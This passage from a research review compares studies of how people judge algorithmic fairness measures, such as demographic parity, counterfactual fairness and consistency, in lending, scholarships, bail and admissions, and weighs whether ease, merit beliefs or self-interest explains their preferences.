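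Participants could also apply the group measures to combinations of attributes, such as young women, instead of one attribute at a time, and 13 preferred to use combinations. On average, they would tolerate a gap of 9 percentage points between groups and 13 points between these smaller subgroups. Four people explained that considering more factors called for more leeway.

### What they gave as reasons

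Most of the reasons were moral. The nine people who put an individual measure first said that group measures overlook differences between individuals. Supporters of conditional statistical parity pointed out that savings and jobs help to predict who will repay, and five people thought it fairer to compare applicants in the same kind of job than to compare all applicants together. Five people objected to demographic parity because it ignores qualifications. They evidently understood what the rule allows and disliked it. Similarly, people in Saha and colleagues' surveys who understood parity better tended to like it less.

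A few of the reasons participants gave did concern ease. Five participants doubted that anyone could measure similarity objectively, which counted against the consistency score. Three liked counterfactual fairness because it seemed to avoid that problem by changing only the applicant's group. One participant later argued that the consistency score would require explaining what a "neighbor" is, whereas counterfactual fairness only involves switching male to female.

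Counterfactual fairness was this simple only because of how the tool calculated it. The tool changed an applicant's recorded group, left every other fact alone and ran the prediction again. In Kusner and colleagues' insurance example, their full definition would also change the likely colour of the car. Under the tool's method, that insurer would score 100% if it kept no record of race, because there would be nothing to switch. Similarly, one participant found the measure unhelpful because switching an applicant's group hardly changed any predictions, but she could see a difference when she compared age groups.

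Eight of the 18 participants found the tool mentally demanding. One called comparing the measures "mind-twisting", and another needed half an hour to understand them. Six wanted to know what the measures meant in practice, including one who could follow the calculations but said they "don't know what the point is". Luo and colleagues did not test comprehension or report which measures participants found difficult. All but one had a degree, so people with less education might have struggled more.

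The study therefore shows that many people like the idea of individual fairness, but it does not show that they find it easier to judge. Participants did not have to decide whether two applicants were alike, because the tool selected each applicant's neighbours and reported both individual measures as percentages for the whole system.

### How three teams compromised

Luo and colleagues then divided the 18 participants into three teams, and 17 attended. Each team had to agree unanimously on a measure or a combination of measures. The researchers had put people with similar preferences in different teams so there would be something to negotiate.

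One team voted until only conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness were left, then split three to three. A supporter of counterfactual fairness objected that under a group measure, someone with the same income could get a loan ahead of him because of their group. A supporter of conditional statistical parity replied that he would choose individual fairness only if he were being selfish. The team agreed to check the whole system with conditional statistical parity and use counterfactual fairness to reconsider a case when somebody complained.

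In the second team, everyone presented their favourites and nobody changed their mind. They too agreed to start with conditional statistical parity, followed by both individual measures. Two people dominated the third team's debate, which ended with counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second.

Mixed solutions are unsurprising when team members hold opposing views and each has a veto. But the first team's arrangement also makes sense because a complaint usually comes from one person about one decision, and a group rate cannot settle it.

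### Grades, rankings and group totals

Luo and colleagues asked people to choose a measure, whereas Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, asked 480 Americans to rate how fairly a school district had ranked eight students for scholarships. The scholarships ranged from $8,000 for first place to $1,000 for last. One table listed the students' grades and groups, a second gave the proposed ranking, and a third showed how much money each group would receive in total. Some participants saw Black and white students, and others saw a "purple" and a "yellow" group.

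The researchers added the table of totals after pilot studies in which some people had summed each group's awards by hand to explain their ratings. When the groups differed in size, however, the totals could make the awards look more lopsided than they were. In one example, six Black students received $28,000 in total and two white students received $8,000, or about $4,700 for each Black student and $4,000 for each white student.

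Participants strongly preferred rankings that followed the grades. When the groups were equal in size, they rated a ranking in grade order as fair even if it placed every member of one group above every member of the other. They gave lower ratings to rankings that mixed the groups evenly but departed from grade order. Group balance may have mattered a little. Among rankings in grade order, the evenly mixed one did better in all four versions with equal-sized groups, but not consistently when one group was larger.

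Participants' preference for grade order was closer to meritocratic fairness, which forbids favouring a worse candidate over a better one, than to individual fairness. In half of the versions, the students' grades ran from 92 to 99, so ranking them by grade gave one student eight times as much money as another for seven extra marks. Individual fairness would count against treating such similar students so differently. Participants did show some concern for similarity, because they tolerated departures from grade order more when the grades were close together, most clearly with equal groups.

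In many of the written comments, participants complained that students with lower grades had received more money. In others, they asked about the students' backgrounds and the obstacles those students had faced. The instructions described the awards as merit scholarships, which gave participants a reason to rely on grades.

Race also affected the ratings. One ranking in grade order put all six members of the larger group above both members of the smaller one. When the larger group was Black, 92% of participants rated this ranking favourably, compared with 70% when it was white. Another ranking, which few people liked, showed the opposite pattern, with 5% rating it favourably when the larger group was Black and 18% when it was white. The grades were the same in each comparison, so the difficulty of reading the tables cannot explain the differences.

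In the same team's later experiment with yellow and purple bars, participants saw no grades and looked for an even mix of colours. People apparently judge a ranking by merit when they can see it, and by group balance when they can see only groups.

### Ten people and two algorithms

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, the 2019 study in which demographic parity best matched most people's choices, participants saw ten invented people at a time, with colours showing each person's sex and race. They also saw two algorithms' predictions and the actual outcomes, such as whether a defendant had reoffended. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory in up to 20 comparisons. A program chose each new comparison to narrow down which fairness measure best fitted their answers.

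The program considered four measures, all of them about groups. Apart from demographic parity, these required groups to have equal shares of:

- wrong predictions of any kind
- wrong predictions among people who did reoffend
- wrong predictions among people whom the algorithm expected to reoffend

Each scenario had 100 participants. The program confidently matched 80% of them to demographic parity when the predictions concerned crime and 73% when the predictions concerned skin cancer. It matched no more than 4% to any other measure.

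The result cannot show that people prefer group parity to individual fairness, because individual fairness was not among the candidate measures. The program would have assigned someone who compared pairs of similar people to the nearest group measure, or to none. Srivastava and colleagues leave to future work whether people are more sensitive to individual or group unfairness.

Demographic parity also took the least effort of the four measures, because participants could check it from the predictions alone. Each of the other measures required comparing the predictions with what had happened. One typical explanation, "It expected only black females to reoffend", refers only to the predictions.

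Srivastava and colleagues tried to reduce this difference in effort by showing 20 people in each scenario the figures for all four measures. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 people in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario, well below the 73% it matched there without the figures. The researchers nevertheless conclude that their finding held up. The samples were small, and the new version also made people explain their choices by picking from menus. Even so, some people in the cancer scenario may have relied on demographic parity because the alternatives took more work.

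### Loan officers and data scientists

If people favour individual fairness because statistics is difficult, those with statistical training should be more willing to use group measures. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, found this pattern at an Italian bank. In 2020 they held separate online workshops for six loan officers and six data scientists, who examined 1,000 real loan applications.

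The loan officers agreed that group fairness mattered but focused on individuals, especially whether an applicant could afford the loan. One asked why someone who could afford to repay should get different answers for a car loan and a healthcare loan. The data scientists preferred group measures and seldom mentioned individual fairness. One asked, "How do we assess that two people are similar?"

The contrast was weaker when the two professions examined the data. Both asked for acceptance rates by characteristics such as sex and citizenship, and both liked comparing individual applications. A data scientist called the comparison "maybe the coolest part". Both also had trouble with group and individual information when it was displayed poorly. They found diagrams linking applicants' characteristics to outcomes too complex and did not understand how an early version of the software calculated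 similarity.

Loan officers who could read the group figures still disagreed about what they meant. One noticed that the bank rejected foreign applicants about 10% more often and thought the difference was "not so small". Another saw nothing unusual in the bank approving more citizens, because citizens usually earn more.

This is weak evidence about which kind of fairness is easier to judge. Each profession met as one group, so its members influenced one another. Besides having different training from the data scientists, the loan officers had spent years dealing with one customer at a time. That could explain their interest in individual cases even if they found group rates easy to judge.

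### Choosing a policy and choosing a person

Experiments on selection decisions test this more cleanly, because participants read the same facts whether they were choosing a person or a general rule. Munguia Gomez (2023), in *Fairness and Merit in the Selection of Advantaged and Disadvantaged Applicants*, gave 190 people at a college admissions conference a table describing two applicants who were identical except that one had a higher test score and a richer family. Some participants first decided which applicant to admit. Others first chose between two admissions policies, and the same table described the type of applicant each policy would favour.

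Of the participants who first chose between applicants, 70% admitted the richer applicant with the higher score. Of those who first chose between policies, only 37% chose the one that favoured such applicants. Everyone then immediately made the other decision with the same figures in front of them, and about 40% contradicted their first choice.

| Participants | Chose the higher-scoring person | Chose the policy favouring the higher-scoring person |
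|---|---|---|
| Admissions officers, first decision | 70% | 37% |
| Technology workers choosing whom to interview | 64% | 53% |
| 802 online participants, policy covering only one pair | 57% | 46% |
| 716 online participants, told of two views of fairness and left free to weigh them | 55% | 29% |

In the technology experiment, the candidates were a man who had scored 8.1 out of 10 on a coding test and a woman who had scored 8.0. The experiment with 802 people is the most informative, because the policy would apply to a single pair of applicants and then expire, so choosing the policy had exactly the same consequences as choosing the person. The gap between the two kinds of choice still remained.

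Munguia Gomez attributes the gap to two standards of fairness. He argues that people give more weight to what each person has earned when choosing between individuals (microjustice), and to how opportunities are distributed overall when choosing a policy (macrojustice). Participants' ratings of their own motives only partly supported this. In the experiment with 802 people, the ratings helped explain the gap only when participants gave them after choosing.

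The last experiment in the table provides stronger evidence. Another 630 people read about the same two views but were told that their university put the overall distribution first. This instruction reduced the share who chose the higher-scoring person from 55% to 41% but hardly affected the choice of policy (29% and 27%). Most people who had to choose a person still thought that the higher-scoring applicant was the fairer choice, so the instruction changed their choices more than their views of what was fair.

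Nobody saw a selection rate, so these were not judgements of group parity. But they raise a problem for any comparison of individual and group fairness questions. A person who hears about two applicants may apply a different standard from one who hears about a general rule, even when both understand the same numbers. If people answer the two kinds of question differently, that alone is not evidence that one was harder.

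### Ease and the rival explanations

None of the participants in the study by Luo and colleagues put demographic parity first, although it requires the fewest facts and had the highest estimated score of the four parity rules in Saha and colleagues' survey. Five people chose the consistency score, whose notion of similarity is much harder to define. This suggests that people do not simply favour the easiest measure. However, the tool did all the arithmetic, so its users had less reason to avoid laborious measures than someone working from a list.

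Ease is a better explanation of the results of Srivastava and colleagues, whose main participants had to do their own counting. In the crime scenario, however, demographic parity matched 77% of participants without a degree and 79% of those with one. If ease explained the results, people with less education might be expected to rely more on the simplest measure. Any effect of ease in that study also favoured one group measure over others and had nothing to do with individual fairness.

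Belief in merit fits more of the evidence. It can explain why people preferred grade order, why Luo and colleagues' participants objected to demographic parity, and why Saxena and colleagues' participants preferred to divide a loan in proportion to repayment rates. It does not explain why most of Srivastava and colleagues' participants seemed to disregard who had really reoffended. One reason may be that asking which algorithm is "more discriminatory" directs attention to groups, while asking who should receive a merit scholarship directs it to individuals.

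Self-interest probably had some influence on the people choosing credit measures, since any of them might apply for a loan and several explained their choices by imagining how the system would treat them. One said that if people similar to them were predicted to have good credit, they should be too. But the participants who judged scholarships or selected invented applicants had nothing to gain and still put achievement first when comparing individuals.

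People's political leanings affect their views on some kinds of fairness more than others. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, described algorithms for hiring and bail to 1,193 people. Some read about an algorithm that treated everyone equally whatever their group, and others read about one that gave priority either to groups that had suffered discrimination or to groups that had been favoured. People of all political leanings approved of equal treatment and condemned priority for favoured groups.

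Participants disagreed about helping groups that had suffered discrimination. In hiring, liberals rated this as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated it as poorly as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, opinion divided by race instead. Lima and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are disadvantaged. Participants read only short descriptions and had no rates to calculate, so a dislike of arithmetic cannot explain these opinions. In the 2019 crime scenario, demographic parity matched the choices of similar shares of liberals (80%) and conservatives (74%), but fewer than one in five participants were conservative.

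None of these studies randomly assigned people to an individual task or a matching group task with known right answers. The experiments by Munguia Gomez come closest, because they used random assignment and identical facts, but their choice had no right answer. To separate ease from preference, researchers would have to draw both tasks from the same hiring records, include both fair and biased firms, and tell participants which applicants count as similar and which rates should be equal. They could then compare accuracy and time on the two tasks, and ask separately which kind of fairness people care about more.
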